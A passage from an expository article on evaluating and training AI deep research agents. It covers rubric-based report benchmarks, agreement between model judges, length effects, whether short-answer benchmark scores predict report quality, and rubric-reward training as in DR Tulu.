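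A single expert report covers only about half of these questions. The median across report types is 54%, or 53% when the report being measured does not count towards the list. Some reports are short or have a narrower purpose, so this doesn't mean that analysts disagree about half of what matters. Reports on one company cover 73% of their type's questions, while retrospective reviews cover 33%.

The choice of expert report also changes the scores. The researchers had ten agents write reports on one task of each type, each drawn from one of the expert reports. When they kept only the questions that the task's source report addressed, scores rose by 10.5 points and the ranking's Kendall correlation with the full ranking fell to 0.60, which means about nine of the 45 pairs of agents changed order. Using fewer questions explains part of the drop in correlation, since random sets of the same size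 gave 0.81. Random sets with the same mix of common and less common questions gave 0.74.

The researchers also drew expert reports at random, 200 times for each number of reports:

| Expert reports per type | Questions covered | Correlation with the full ranking | Draws with a different winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 0.69 | 24% |
| 3 | 79% | 0.79 | 0% |
| 10 | 96% | 0.95 | 0% |

This is a reason for caution about benchmarks such as DeepResearch Bench II, which takes each task's requirements from one expert article. But Wang, Wang and colleagues only removed questions from a finished list, rather than writing a new rubric from each report, and they tested only financial research in Chinese. Their method also favours what analysts usually do. An original analysis found in only one or two reports normally drops off the list, although it may be the most valuable part of a report.

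Two model judges, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GPT-6-luna, graded the agents' reports separately. They agreed on 85.4% of checkpoints, with a kappa of 0.71, and their rankings of the agents correlated at 0.87, but GPT-6-luna's scores were 8 points lower on average. The leader, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 59.5 with one judge and 50.6 with the other, so an absolute score is hard to interpret without knowing which judge gave it.

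The first author, a graduate student in finance, checked 300 of these verdicts without seeing the judges' decisions. Kappa between the author and each judge was 0.49 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and 0.43 for GPT-6-luna, partly because a third of the sample was deliberately drawn from cases where the judges disagreed. After reweighting to match the full set of verdicts, raw agreement was 81% and 78%. When both judges had marked a checkpoint as unmet, the author considered it met in 22% of cases, which suggests that the judges miss relevant passages. However, one person who helped design the benchmark is a weak standard, and the researchers do not present the audit as independent validation.

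The judges agreed far less about faulty reasoning than about missing content. When the researchers asked them to look for ten kinds of flaw, such as overstated causes or calculations that readers cannot check, the median kappa was 0.16. One judge flagged 341 questions for sources unsuited to the claims they supported and the other flagged 25, with only eight in common. The researchers therefore kept these flaws out of the score, so a report can get full marks for comparing a firm with competitors even if it chose the wrong competitors.

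To test whether the score depends on a report's content, the researchers deleted every passage that answered a chosen question and had the whole report graded again. On 27 such questions, the average score fell from 0.64 to 0.21 with one judge and from 0.57 to 0.19 with the other. Scores on questions whose answers included none of the deleted text changed by about 0.03, no more than when a judge graded the same report twice.

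### Whether length buys points

Longer reports tend to score higher on LifeSearch and RubricAtlas. On RubricAtlas, doubling the length goes with about 6 more points from one judge and 4 from the other. *DRBench Pro* tested the effect of length more directly by having seven models repeat 24 tasks with a target of 1,200 words. Reports by Qwen3.8 Max shrank from about 2,250 words to 1,200, and its score fell from 49.1% to 43.3%. Some models also changed places in the ranking, although not all of them kept to the target.

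Other tests did not find that graders reward length. Wang, Wang and colleagues lengthened 30 reports by 40%, either with irrelevant text from another field or by repeating paragraphs. On average, the longer versions scored 0 to 1.1 points higher than the unchanged reports did when graded again, a difference within the range of chance. In *DEER* (2025), a benchmark for expert reports, length had almost no correlation with quality scores across 800 reports.

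Both sets of findings can be true because useful content takes up space. Adding 200 words on battery buses lengthens the bus report and meets a requirement, while repeating 200 words about hydrogen only lengthens it. A benchmark that counts the requirements a report meets will therefore show a link between length and score even if its judge ignores length. Lin found a similar pattern in exam answers. Longer answers to the same question scored higher, with a correlation of 0.6 to 0.7, but writers who generally wrote more had no advantage over other writers.

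The padding test does not rule out a modest length bias. With only 30 reports, it could exclude only gains above about 3 points, and the overall link between length and score predicts a gain close to that limit, 3.1 points for 40% more text. The test also did not include the most likely kind of padding, on-topic text that adds nothing. The Gaussian report on LongJudgeBench was full of such text and got a high mark, although from a judge that was giving an overall score.

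*Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (Fan, Niu and colleagues, 2025) measured repetition separately because judges that read a whole report often miss it. A judge compared each report's paragraphs in pairs and rated how much they overlapped. Among the four products tested in 2025, Gemini's wrote the longest reports and repeated itself most. It came second for comprehensiveness and last for overall quality. Perplexity's wrote the shortest reports, repeated itself least and came last for comprehensiveness.

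It therefore helps to compare reports of similar length. On RubricAtlas, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the longest reports and ranked first. In comparisons limited to reports on the same task with lengths within 20% of each other, Claude Opus 5.5 won 52% and GLM-5.3 won 60%. Claude Opus 5.5 still ranked first under a different statistical adjustment for length, so its lead may be real, but it is small.

### What a score of 60% means

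A score of 60% on a rubric benchmark does not necessarily mean that a report is 60% as good as an expert's. LifeSearch ranks models against one another, so its scores do not show whether a professional given a day for the task would get 95% or 55%.

RubricAtlas gives a rough idea of how low an expert's score could be. If a typical expert report covers 54% of the questions, it could score at most about 54, even if it answered each of those questions perfectly. The limit would be lower still, because the less common questions count double. The best agent's score of 50.6 or 59.5 is in the same range. A score near 60 can therefore be compatible with professional practice, but this does not prove that agents match analysts, because the analysts were not writing to satisfy the list and the score ignores errors.

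*Deep FinResearch Bench* (Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2026) graded reports by agents and professional analysts on the same scale. The researchers, from the bank JPMorgan Chase, collected 100 reports that analysts at two financial firms had written on 25 large American companies. Four agents then wrote reports on the same companies and periods, with instructions based on the structure of the firms' reports. GPT-5 graded the reports from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent). The table compares the agents with one of the firms. The agents are from 2025, so their scores are out of date.

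| Author | Comprehensiveness | Assumptions | Coherence | Depth | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional analysts | 2.73 | 1.91 | 3.00 | 3.73 | 2.84 |
| Gemini | 2.09 | 2.00 | 2.20 | 3.00 | 2.31 |
| Perplexity | 2.00 | 1.90 | 2.20 | 2.40 | 2.12 |
| OpenAI | 2.00 | 1.45 | 2.10 | 2.60 | 2.02 |
| Grok | 2.00 | 1.70 | 1.80 | 2.60 | 2.02 |

Professional analysts scored 2.84 on the scale of 1 to 4, about 61% of the way from worst to best, and the agents were between 34% and 44%. Without the analysts' scores, a reader would probably have judged the agents against a 4, which nobody reached.

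The size of the gap depends on which model judges the reports. In a small trial with eight experts, GPT-5 agreed with people on 80% of comparisons between reports, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 54% and Claude Sonnet 4 on 31%, so the researchers chose GPT-5.

The forecasts in financial reports can also be checked against what happened, without a judge. The analysts' revenue forecasts were off by about 11% on average, and the agents' by 19 to 25%. The analysts' buy or sell recommendations had the right direction 53% of the time after six months, and the agents' 62 to 77%. The agents may have had an unfair advantage because they wrote their reports later, in some cases after the companies had published their results. The researchers told them to use only earlier sources and found that nearly all the sources they cited were early enough, but an agent can be influenced by a page it doesn't cite.

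### Comparing two reports directly

When no expert has scored the reports, asking which of two is better avoids the problem of interpreting a score such as 60%. *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) combines such comparisons with ordinary requirements. Its benchmark has 40 tasks from DeepResearch Bench, DeepResearch Bench II and ResearchRubrics, and 360 reports from nine systems.

A judge first scores each report individually on 776 requirements, mostly about whether it did what the user asked. It then compares pairs of reports on 323 guidelines, mostly about reasoning, synthesis and readability. For each guideline, a program finds the relevant passages in both reports, and the judge compares them twice, once in each order. The judge can also check important claims against outside sources.

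Human annotators compared 80 pairs of reports without knowing which systems had written them. The full method chose the same report, or the same tie, in 69 of the 80 cases (86%), with a kappa of 0.746. GPT-5.5, when asked only to compare the two reports, matched the annotators in 84% of cases, and 80 pairs are too few to tell whether the full method does better. The original benchmarks' scoring methods matched the annotators in only 64% of cases. So when two reports answer the same request, the one with the higher benchmark score is often not the one people prefer.

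Wu and colleagues also had a model edit 40 reports to make one better, one worse and one equally good version of each, and had people confirm the result. The full method recognised 32 of the 40 improvements but only 19 of the 40 worse versions. When the judge had to score each report separately on the same points, it recognised six of the improvements. The researchers chose the cut-off for a tie using these same revisions, so the figures are probably somewhat too high.

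ChatGPT's deep research, running on GPT-6, came first with 83.1, followed by LongCat with 82.6. Several of the researchers work at Meituan, which makes LongCat. Although their total scores were close, LongCat scored almost 8 points higher than ChatGPT in reasoning and almost 6 points lower in readability. Gemini's product scored 51.2.

The method never called a tie in the seven cases where people did, so it tends to pick a winner even when readers see no difference. Agreement was lowest, at 59%, on which report had better evidence. Checking claims against outside sources did not change the overall agreement, which stayed at 69 of 80, although in other tests a fact audit has changed the ranking of systems. A comparison also cannot show whether the better report is good enough to act on. For example, one of the two bus reports would win even if both overlooked the closure of the only hydrogen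 plant.

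## Whether a high short-answer score predicts a good report

People who pay for a deep research system usually want its reports, but the companies that sell these systems mainly cite scores on closed questions. A buyer who relies on those scores assumes that an agent good at finding one answer will also be good at writing a report.

### What the companies offer as evidence

Haas and Tadepalli credited Google's Deep Research Max, released in April 2026, with "rigorous factuality and expert-grade analysis". They also wrote that Google had taught its agents to weigh conflicting evidence. They supported these claims with a chart of scores on benchmarks that they said track retrieval and reasoning, and a chart of the new agent's win rates against the December 2025 version in an internal evaluation by experts.

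The benchmark scores come from public tests that outsiders can repeat, but nobody grades a report in those tests. The win rates are closer to what a buyer wants to know, but they compare Google's agent only with its predecessor. If the experts preferred the new agent's report in 70% of pairs, for example, that would show progress, but the new reports could still be poor. Haas and Tadepalli do not explain who the experts were, what the tasks were or what counted as a win.

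In February 2025, OpenAI described its agent's reports as being at the level of a research analyst. Its evidence was the agent's scores on GAIA and HLE, plus an internal evaluation on expert-level tasks, in which experts judged that the agent had automated several hours of difficult manual work. The internal evaluation was the most relevant evidence of the three because experts looked at output on professional tasks. However, OpenAI chose the tasks and set the standard for passing, and it published only a few examples.

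In its internal evaluation, OpenAI also found that the agent's pass rate was more closely related to a task's estimated economic value than to how many hours it would take a person. It concluded that different things are hard for models and for people. So although BrowseComp is very hard for people, an agent that answers 90% of its questions might still fail at something a transport planner does easily, such as trusting a trial report over a brochure.

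OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of GPT-6 Astra lists BrowseComp under the heading "Professional", in the same table as the company's internal design and data science tasks. BrowseComp includes questions such as the one about Plastic Man, but the heading could easily lead a reader to take the model's score of 91.5% as a measure of professional research.

### The argument against the inference

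The case against judging reports by short-answer scores has five steps:

1. A short-answer benchmark marks only the final answer.
2. The value of a report depends on many claims, on which ones the writer selects, on how the writer weighs conflicting evidence, and on whether the report admits doubt.
3. An agent can get a short answer right without doing these things well.
4. So a system can score highly on short-answer benchmarks and write poor reports.
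5. Real systems show this mismatch.

The opening claim is true of GAIA, HLE and BrowseComp. DeepSearchQA is a partial exception because it checks every item on a list, but it still does not check the agent's reasons for including each one.

Short-answer questions do require some of these skills. To answer a BrowseComp question, an agent has to weigh evidence by comparing candidates and deciding which pages to trust. But the answer has to fit every clue in the question, so the agent can usually tell when a candidate is wrong. Nothing in the official's request about buses rules out the brochure's range of 350 km, which answers it as neatly as the trial's winter figure of 240 km. An agent also gets no credit for admitting doubt on a closed question.

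A system can do well on short-answer questions and badly on reports, but short-answer scores could still be a useful guide to report quality across many systems. Sprint times, for example, predict long-jump distances fairly well across a large group of athletes, even though some fast sprinters are poor jumpers. The argument therefore depends on whether short-answer scores predict report quality, which only measurements can settle.

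### A perfect finder and a fine writer

One hypothetical system can find any fact on the web but treats all sources as equally reliable. Another searches poorly but judges evidence well, explains it clearly and identifies gaps in its information. On BrowseComp, the first might score 100% and the second 10%, even though the second might write better reports.

Suppose both write a report on the hydrogen buses, and a rubric gives six points for facts and four for analysis. The facts include prices, winter range and the planned closure of the only hydrogen plant. The analysis points are for ranking the sources by reliability, explaining why two cities had different results, making a recommendation and stating what is still unknown.

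| | Points available | Finder | Writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Analysis | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 10 | 6 | 6 |

Both reports score 60%, despite the 90-point gap on BrowseComp. The finder's report would score higher if the rubric gave more points for facts, and the writer's would score higher if it gave more points for analysis. A judge that doesn't look anything up, like the one in DeepResearch Bench, would probably give the writer's report the higher score.

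The official would probably find the finder's report more useful. It contains both the 350 km and 240 km figures, so a careful reader can see the conflict and investigate it. The writer's report would give a well-argued recommendation but omit the fact that the hydrogen plant is about to close. It might include a note that little was found about supply, but the official would still have to do the search.

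A low short-answer score predicts bad reports more reliably than a high score predicts good ones. A system that cannot find evidence will write incomplete reports however well it reasons, while a system that can find it may write good or bad ones. But a system with a low score may still write good reports, because BrowseComp's answers are much harder to find than most of the material a report needs. A system that scores 50% on BrowseComp may do well on a request that depends on well-known sources.

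### Objections to the argument

The website Steel.dev lists a BrowseComp score of 92.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, a setup in which four agents work in parallel, while GPT-5.6 Sol scores 63.4% on LifeSearch. The 29-point difference does not measure how much worse the model is at writing reports than at finding answers, because the BrowseComp score is a share of questions and the LifeSearch score is a weighted share of requirements. The level of the LifeSearch scores is also partly a design choice. Wang, Jin and colleagues tightened tasks that turned out to be too easy, and with stricter requirements the same reports might have scored 40%. The argument here depends instead on whether the systems with the best short-answer scores also write the best reports.

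Training a model to write reports can also make it better at short-answer questions, as happened with the open model DR Tulu. Defenders of short-answer tests can cite this as evidence that the two tasks share some skills, and they surely do. But a buyer needs to know whether a model that does well on short answers will also write good reports, and DR Tulu's improvement does not show that.

A more serious objection is that finding information is the bottleneck in writing a report, so a test of finding is a good test of report writing. LifeSearch gives this some support, because the models that took more steps generally scored higher, from GLM-5.2 with 11 steps per task to GPT-5.6 Sol with 86. A step is one decision by the model, which may involve several searches or none.

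The pattern is weaker among models that do similar amounts of work. Hy4 Preview took 40 steps and Claude Opus 5 took 39, but Claude Opus 5 scored 6.4 points higher. Hy3 took 31 steps and scored 38.9%, while Kimi-K3 took 19 and scored 45.8%. The amount of text a model produces during a run does not determine the score either. Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 each produced about 49,000 tokens per task, including queries and reasoning, but their scores differed by 6.9 points. Wang, Jin and colleagues interpret this as a sign that combining the evidence is central. However, their comparison does not separate the search from the writing, unlike an experiment described in a later section that replaced only the writing stage.

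Even if report quality is limited mainly by how well a system finds information, BrowseComp may test the wrong kind of searching. Kimi-K3 scores 91.2% on BrowseComp, slightly above GPT-5.6 Sol's 90.4%, so it must be able to search persistently. But on LifeSearch it took less than a quarter as many steps as GPT-5.6 Sol. The most likely explanation is that open requests have no clear stopping point, unlike BrowseComp questions.

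The remaining objection is that the same models lead both kinds of test, so it hardly matters which one a buyer consults. Published scores allow at least a rough check of this claim.

### Scores for the same models

LifeSearch tested 12 models, and eight of them also have published scores on HLE with tools. Seven of the HLE scores come from one table in *GLM-5.3*, the Chinese company Z.ai's release page for that model. The eighth, for Claude Opus 5, comes from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra announcement, which also gives the BrowseComp scores for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The other three BrowseComp scores come from Steel.dev.

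| Model | LifeSearch | HLE with tools | BrowseComp |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63.4% | 64.5% | 90.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.1% | 63.6% | 90.8% |
| GLM-5.3 | 49.2% | 62.5% | – |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 47.5% | 56.2% | – |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 46.9% | 60.0% | 83.4% |
| Kimi-K3 | 45.8% | 59.8% | 91.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 41.9% | 57.9% | 84.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 37.1% | 54.7% | – |

HLE and LifeSearch rank the models similarly. The rank correlation is 0.79 for the seven models in Z.ai's table and 0.86 with Claude Opus 5 included. If seven models were ranked at random, a correlation of 0.79 or stronger, in either direction, would occur about 5% of the time. This is evidence of a link, but it comes from very few models.

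Much of the agreement comes from the models at the top and bottom of the table. For the five models from GLM-5.3 to Claude Opus 4.8, whose LifeSearch scores are within about 7 points of one another, the correlation is only 0.40. A buyer choosing between similar products is comparing models with close scores like these. HLE scores are also a poor guide to how much reports will differ. GPT-5.6 Sol leads Claude Opus 5 by 0.9 points on HLE but by 7.3 points on LifeSearch.

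HLE hardly depends on search, yet it is the short-answer test whose ranking resembles the report ranking. The reason is probably general ability, since stronger models tend to do better at most things. Z.ai's table has scores for all seven models on seven other tests, none of which involves writing research reports on open requests. Their correlations with LifeSearch range from 0.04 to 0.86. Terminal Bench 2.1, a test of work at a computer's command line, reaches 0.75. CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find security flaws in software, reaches 0.86 and predicts report scores about as well as HLE does. A high short-answer score may therefore show little more than that a model is strong in general.

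GPT-6 Astra does not seem to fit the pattern. It scores 57.2% on HLE with tools, about seven points below GPT-5.6 Sol, and that would place it near Claude Opus 4.8. Yet ChatGPT's deep research running on GPT-6 came first of the nine systems that Wu and colleagues compared in CompareDR. This is only weak evidence, because that product may have used a different GPT-6 model, and the two HLE scores come from different testers.

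Only five models have scores on both BrowseComp and LifeSearch, too few for a meaningful rank correlation, so how well BrowseComp predicts LifeSearch scores has not been measured. The five pairs of scores are not encouraging, because Kimi-K3 has the highest BrowseComp score but the second-lowest LifeSearch score. The top three models on BrowseComp are within 0.8 points of one another, or about ten questions, a gap that chance could produce, but they are almost 18 points apart on LifeSearch.

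The mismatch may partly reflect how the companies ran the tests. On BrowseComp, Anthropic let Claude Opus 5 use up to 10 million tokens per question, and Steel.dev reports that an aid that trims or summarises a long history raised the older model GLM-4.7 from 52.0% to 67.5%. LifeSearch, by contrast, ran every model in the same program. The DeepSeek scores may also belong to different versions of the model, since the BrowseComp score dates from April and the HLE score is for a version labelled 0813, which probably means 13 August.

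### HLE questions rewritten as report tasks

*DEER*, a benchmark from LG AI Research, turns closed questions into report tasks. Its researchers selected 50 HLE questions from 13 fields to match the mix of topics in 5,842 requests to an in-house deep research system. For each question, an expert identified the concepts behind it and wrote a request for a report on them, removing anything that would give away the answer. A second expert reviewed the request. For example, the HLE question about endiandric acid might become a request for a report on how chain-like molecules fold into rings.

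GPT-5.2 graded the reports on a scale of 1 to 10, using the same 101 items for every task and an expert's notes on what a good report should cover. A separate procedure compared each report's claims with the pages it cited and traced claims without their own links to sources cited earlier in the report. When five model judges graded 45 reports this way, their scores had an average correlation of 0.73 with experts' ratings, compared with 0.81 between the experts themselves.

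The study tested models that only reasoned, models that reasoned and searched the web, and full deep research systems. The models are now out of date, but the comparison between setups is still useful. The evidence column covers whether the claims are accurate and whether the cited pages support them.

| Model | Setup | Meeting the request | Analysis | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Reasoning only | 5.54 | 6.21 | 2.11 |
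| | With search | 5.50 | 6.05 | 5.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Reasoning only | 5.08 | 5.70 | 2.27 |
| | With search | 4.57 | 5.14 | 6.92 |
| | Deep research | 4.51 | 5.31 | 5.96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning only | 4.96 | 5.74 | 2.30 |
| | Deep research | 4.66 | 5.56 | 5.90 |
| Qwen3-235B | Reasoning only | 5.03 | 5.32 | 1.14 |
| | With search | 4.22 | 4.44 | 5.10 |
| | Deep research | 4.22 | 4.80 | 6.44 |
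| OpenAI's deep research | Deep research | 4.79 | 5.33 | 6.97 |

Search raised evidence scores by 3.5 to 4.7 points for the three models tested with and without it. This is unsurprising, because a model that has not opened any pages can hardly cite them reliably. But with search, all three models' analysis scores fell by 0.2 to 0.9 points, and their reports met the request less well. DEER suggests that material from many sources can make the problem and the structure of the argument less clear.

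HLE scores would not show this drawback, because a muddled explanation does not lower them, though it does make a report worse. Tools raised the HLE score of every model listed earlier, by 4 to 11 points, because a found fact can turn a wrong answer into a right one.

These results probably understate the value of search for ordinary requests. HLE's designers required questions that a simple search could not answer, so reports based on them favour models that already know the subject. A report on this year's bus prices would depend much more on search. GPT-5.2 also judged its own reports, which could help explain why it ranked first both for meeting the request and for analysis.

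DEER confirms that reports require decisions that closed questions do not. One of the deep research systems' weakest points was scope, or whether a report states what it covers, leaves out and assumes.

### How well the search went and how good the report was

MiroMind, which develops deep research agents, has also published a benchmark, *MiroEval* (2026), that scores the search as well as the report. Its 100 tasks include 70 with text only, which 13 systems attempted. Each system received three scores out of 100 for its work on these tasks:

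- Synthesis is a model judge's assessment of the report, including its coverage, insight and clarity.
- Factuality is the share of the report's claims that another agent, checking them on the web, found to be right.
- Process is a model judge's assessment of the trace, including how widely and deeply the system searched, how critically it treated sources, and how well the report matched what the search had found.

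Systems with better process scores generally wrote better reports. The correlation between the process score and the average of the other two scores was 0.88, partly because the process score takes the finished report into account. The correlation calculated from the published figures is still about 0.78 when only the ratings of the search itself are counted. So better searches tend to go with better reports, as the bottleneck objection would predict.

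Searching widely was not enough to produce a good report, however. Ten of the 13 systems scored between 72 and 79 for breadth, but their combined scores for synthesis and factuality ranged from 66 to 79. Claude's research product, running on Opus 4.6, had the highest breadth score but came seventh for its reports. Depth, which covers following up on findings and reasoning in several steps, varied more, from 42 to 67. Most systems here had enough breadth and still differed a good deal, although Java and colleagues called breadth of search the bottleneck.

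Five of the systems can be paired with BrowseComp scores from Steel.dev. MiroThinker-H1's score is for the system itself, and the other four are for the models the products are named after. Kimi K2.5's score of 78.4% comes from a team of agents running on the model, while a single agent scored 74.9%.

| System | BrowseComp | Synthesis | Factuality |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiroThinker-H1 | 88.2% | 76.7 | 81.1 |
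| Gemini 3.1 Pro Deep Research | 85.9% | 71.2 | 71.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 Research | 83.7% | 67.3 | 69.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 Deep Research | 78.4% | 75.7 | 65.4 |
| MiniMax M2.5 Research | 76.3% | 63.3 | 71.8 |

The top three systems are in the same order on all three measures, so the system that was best at finding answers also wrote the best reports. Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5 are only 2 points apart on BrowseComp, but Kimi's reports scored 12 points higher for synthesis and MiniMax's scored 6 points higher for factuality, so one number can't represent the quality of a report. As with LifeSearch, five pairs are too few for a rank correlation.

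Among all 13 systems, synthesis and factuality had a correlation of about 0.5, so a well-written report was only somewhat more likely to be accurate. Kimi's reports contained 595 wrong claims over the 70 tasks. Manus, an agent product, had the lowest synthesis score, 55.4, but only 191 wrong claims. Kimi's reports made about twice as many claims, which explains part of the difference, but Manus also had a higher share of correct claims, 73% against 65%. Kimi's product somewhat resembles the imagined writer, and Manus the finder.

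MiroMind's own three systems all placed in the top four in MiroEval, which is a reason for caution. But the ranking held up when another model acted as judge, and five experts who ranked ten of the systems on five requests produced nearly the same order.

The weakest link between search and report was traceability. MiroEval's judge checked whether each report's main conclusions could be traced to something in the trace. MiroThinker-H1 scored highest, with 63 out of 100, and most systems scored below 55. Systems scored much higher, from 60 to 87, on whether the main findings of the search made it into the report. They therefore used most of what they found but added a good deal that the search did not account for. Some of the additions may be sound reasoning that the trace did not record, and some may be invention.

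## Training on checkable answers and training on rubrics

Most open research agents of 2025 learned to search by answering closed questions. Developers chose these questions largely because a program can score the answers exactly with almost no compute. Scoring a report requires a rubric and a judge, and few developers of open agents trained with either before DR Tulu.

### Learning from a score

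Reinforcement learning means trying, scoring and adjusting. The model attempts a task several times and a grader gives each attempt a number. The training program then changes the model's internal numbers slightly, so that attempts like the better ones become more likely. It repeats this over thousands of tasks. Many research agents use a version called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each attempt with the others on the same task:

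advantage = (score − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Suppose the model must find the year a city bought its first hydrogen bus. It makes eight attempts, and two give the right year. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, so the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The right attempts get an advantage of +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. The program makes everything the model wrote in the two right attempts more likely, including the search queries. If all eight attempts fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question.

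No reference text exists for the official's request about replacing the bus fleet, so someone has to write a rubric. Experts spent about 22 hours on each LifeSearch task. At that rate, writing rubrics for 9,000 training requests would take about 200,000 hours, or 100 years of full-time work. Grading eight reports against 20 requirements then takes 160 verdicts for each request, and a model judge gets some of them wrong. When two reports score within a few points of each other, training may well reinforce the worse one.

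### Systems rewarded for right answers

Search-R1, an early example from 2025, used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model, mostly on short questions. The agent searched a stored copy of Wikipedia in runs of only two to five turns. Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch, a 30-billion-parameter model released later that year, came from the same line of research but was designed for much longer searches on the live web.

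Researchers can also use right answers to filter training data. In *OpenResearcher*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had a large open model work through about 6,000 closed questions repeatedly without seeing the answers, which produced more than 97,000 traces. They then trained a smaller model to imitate the roughly 55,000 traces that ended in the right answer. The smaller model scored 54.8% on BrowseComp-Plus, compared with 20.8% for an existing model of the same family.

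Neither method checks how the agent reached its answer, so the model also learns from runs that ended in a lucky guess or a remembered fact.

### From a rubric to a reward

DR Tulu, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and several universities, was the first fully open model trained directly to write long research reports. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) started from Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and trained it in two stages.

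In the first stage, the smaller model learned to imitate about 16,000 worked examples of searching and answering that GPT-5 had produced. The examples covered both open requests and closed questions. For closed questions, the researchers discarded every example with a wrong final answer.

The second stage was reinforcement learning on about 9,000 open requests, with no closed questions at all. For most requests, it worked like this:

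1. Before training, a program searches the web for the request, and a language model uses the results to write an initial list of requirements. These stay in force throughout.
2. During training, the agent researches the request several times and writes a report each time.
3. GPT-4.1 reads all the reports, the search results behind them and the current requirements. It then adds a few new requirements that separate the better reports from the worse ones. Some reward strengths, and others penalise faults.
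4. A cheaper model, GPT-4.1-mini, gives each report 0, 0.5 or 1 on each requirement. The weighted total, divided by the sum of the positive weights, is the rubric score.
5. GRPO adjusts the agent.
6. The program drops any added requirement on which all the reports scored the same, ranks the rest by how widely the scores varied, and keeps only the top ones.

In the bus example, suppose the agent writes four reports and GPT-4.1 has added three requirements. All four reports compare hydrogen with battery buses, so the scores for that requirement do not vary and the program drops it. The scores for the winter range are 1, 0, 0 and 1, a standard deviation of 0.5. The scores for dating each price are 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, a standard deviation of 0.22. If there is room for only one of these two, the program keeps the winter range.

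The pruning keeps the rubric useful as the agent improves, but it also removes requirements that every report fails, because their scores have no spread either. If no attempt discovers that the hydrogen plant is closing, the agent can be rewarded for discovering it only if the initial search found it.

Searching makes the requirements more specific. Shao and colleagues had a language model count the requirements that named concrete content, such as two particular benchmarks a report should mention rather than "benchmarks" in general. These made up 22% of the requirements a model wrote from memory, 56% of the initial requirements written after a search, and 52% of those added during training.

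The agent wraps each claim in a tag that identifies its source, ideally a short extract rather than a whole page. An extra reward encourages citations that support relevant claims, and two others cover formatting and the use of search. In the main run, the citation reward was active only for the first 650 steps. When the researchers split a run into one branch with the citation reward and one without, the scores were comparable, so most of the improvement seems to have come from the rubrics.

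### What DR Tulu scored

Shao and colleagues tested the agents on four report benchmarks. SQAv2 and ResearchQA cover scientific literature, HealthBench covers health, and DeepResearch Bench covers general topics. All the systems date from 2025.

| System | Main training signal | SQAv2 | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DeepResearch Bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1-7B | Short answers | 22.2 | −0.1 | 27.9 | 9.5 | 14.9 |
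| WebExplorer-8B | Short answers | 42.5 | 33.7 | 64.8 | 36.7 | 44.4 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch-30B | Short answers | 46.5 | 46.2 | 66.7 | 40.6 | 50.0 |
| Qwen3-8B with DR Tulu's search tools | None for research | 57.2 | 5.9 | 46.3 | 18.2 | 31.9 |
| DR Tulu after imitation | Worked examples | 72.3 | 38.1 | 68.5 | 39.0 | 54.5 |
| DR Tulu after reinforcement learning | Rubrics | 88.3 | 52.8 | 75.7 | 45.4 | 65.6 |
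| OpenAI's deep research | Short answers and rubrics | 79.6 | 53.8 | 79.2 | 46.9 | 64.9 |

HealthBench deducts points for harmful advice, so a score can fall below zero. The paper gives the average after imitation as 53.9, but its four scores average 54.5.

DR Tulu beat Tongyi DeepResearch, a much larger model, by an average of 15.6 points across four benchmarks. About two-thirds of that lead comes from SQAv2, which scores citations, and none of the open agents trained on short answers provided any. The average lead on the other three benchmarks is 6.8 points, which is smaller but still a clear advantage for training on rubrics.

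Scores also varied widely among agents trained on short answers. Search-R1 did worse than the untrained Qwen3-8B, while WebExplorer and Tongyi DeepResearch did much better. Training on closed questions evidently doesn't prevent an agent from writing a passable report. But these systems started from different models, so their scores don't isolate the effect of the training. The writing procedure also matters. WebThinker-32B, another open agent, averaged 28.9 when it answered the requests directly and 50.2 when a fixed procedure guided it through writing a report.

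Medical experts helped build a test of 47 questions about genetic variants that cause disease. DR Tulu recovered fewer of the facts the experts had listed than agents running on GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did, but it was competitive on whether its citations supported its claims and on how it related its sources to one another.

### Transfer from reports to short answers

Shao and colleagues also tested DR Tulu on three short-answer benchmarks. SimpleQA consists of factual questions, 2Wiki requires combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, and WebWalkerQA requires navigating websites.

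| Model | SimpleQA | 2Wiki | WebWalkerQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with the same search tools | 70.5 | 44.0 | 27.9 | 47.5 |
| After imitation | 75.5 | 66.5 | 31.9 | 58.0 |
| After reinforcement learning | 75.9 | 68.9 | 39.0 | 61.3 |

Reinforcement learning on open requests alone raised the average short-answer score by 3.3 points. The agent never received a reward for a short answer in this stage, so it must have improved at something that both tasks require. That was most likely searching, because most of the gain came from WebWalkerQA, which rose 7.1 points, compared with 2.4 on 2Wiki and 0.4 on SimpleQA. The SimpleQA and 2Wiki figures come from samples of 1,000 questions each, so the 0.4-point change on SimpleQA is too small to distinguish from chance.

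The result does not show that training on reports alone makes a model good at closed questions. The imitation stage had already included such questions, and it raised the average by 10.5 points, three times as much as reinforcement learning did. Reinforcement learning may only have improved search habits that the model had learned from GPT-5's examples. A cleaner test would leave closed questions out of both stages. The comparison also lacks a random-reward control, which matters because Qwen models sometimes improve even when rewards are random. The researchers did run that control on report benchmarks, where rubric rewards beat random ones.

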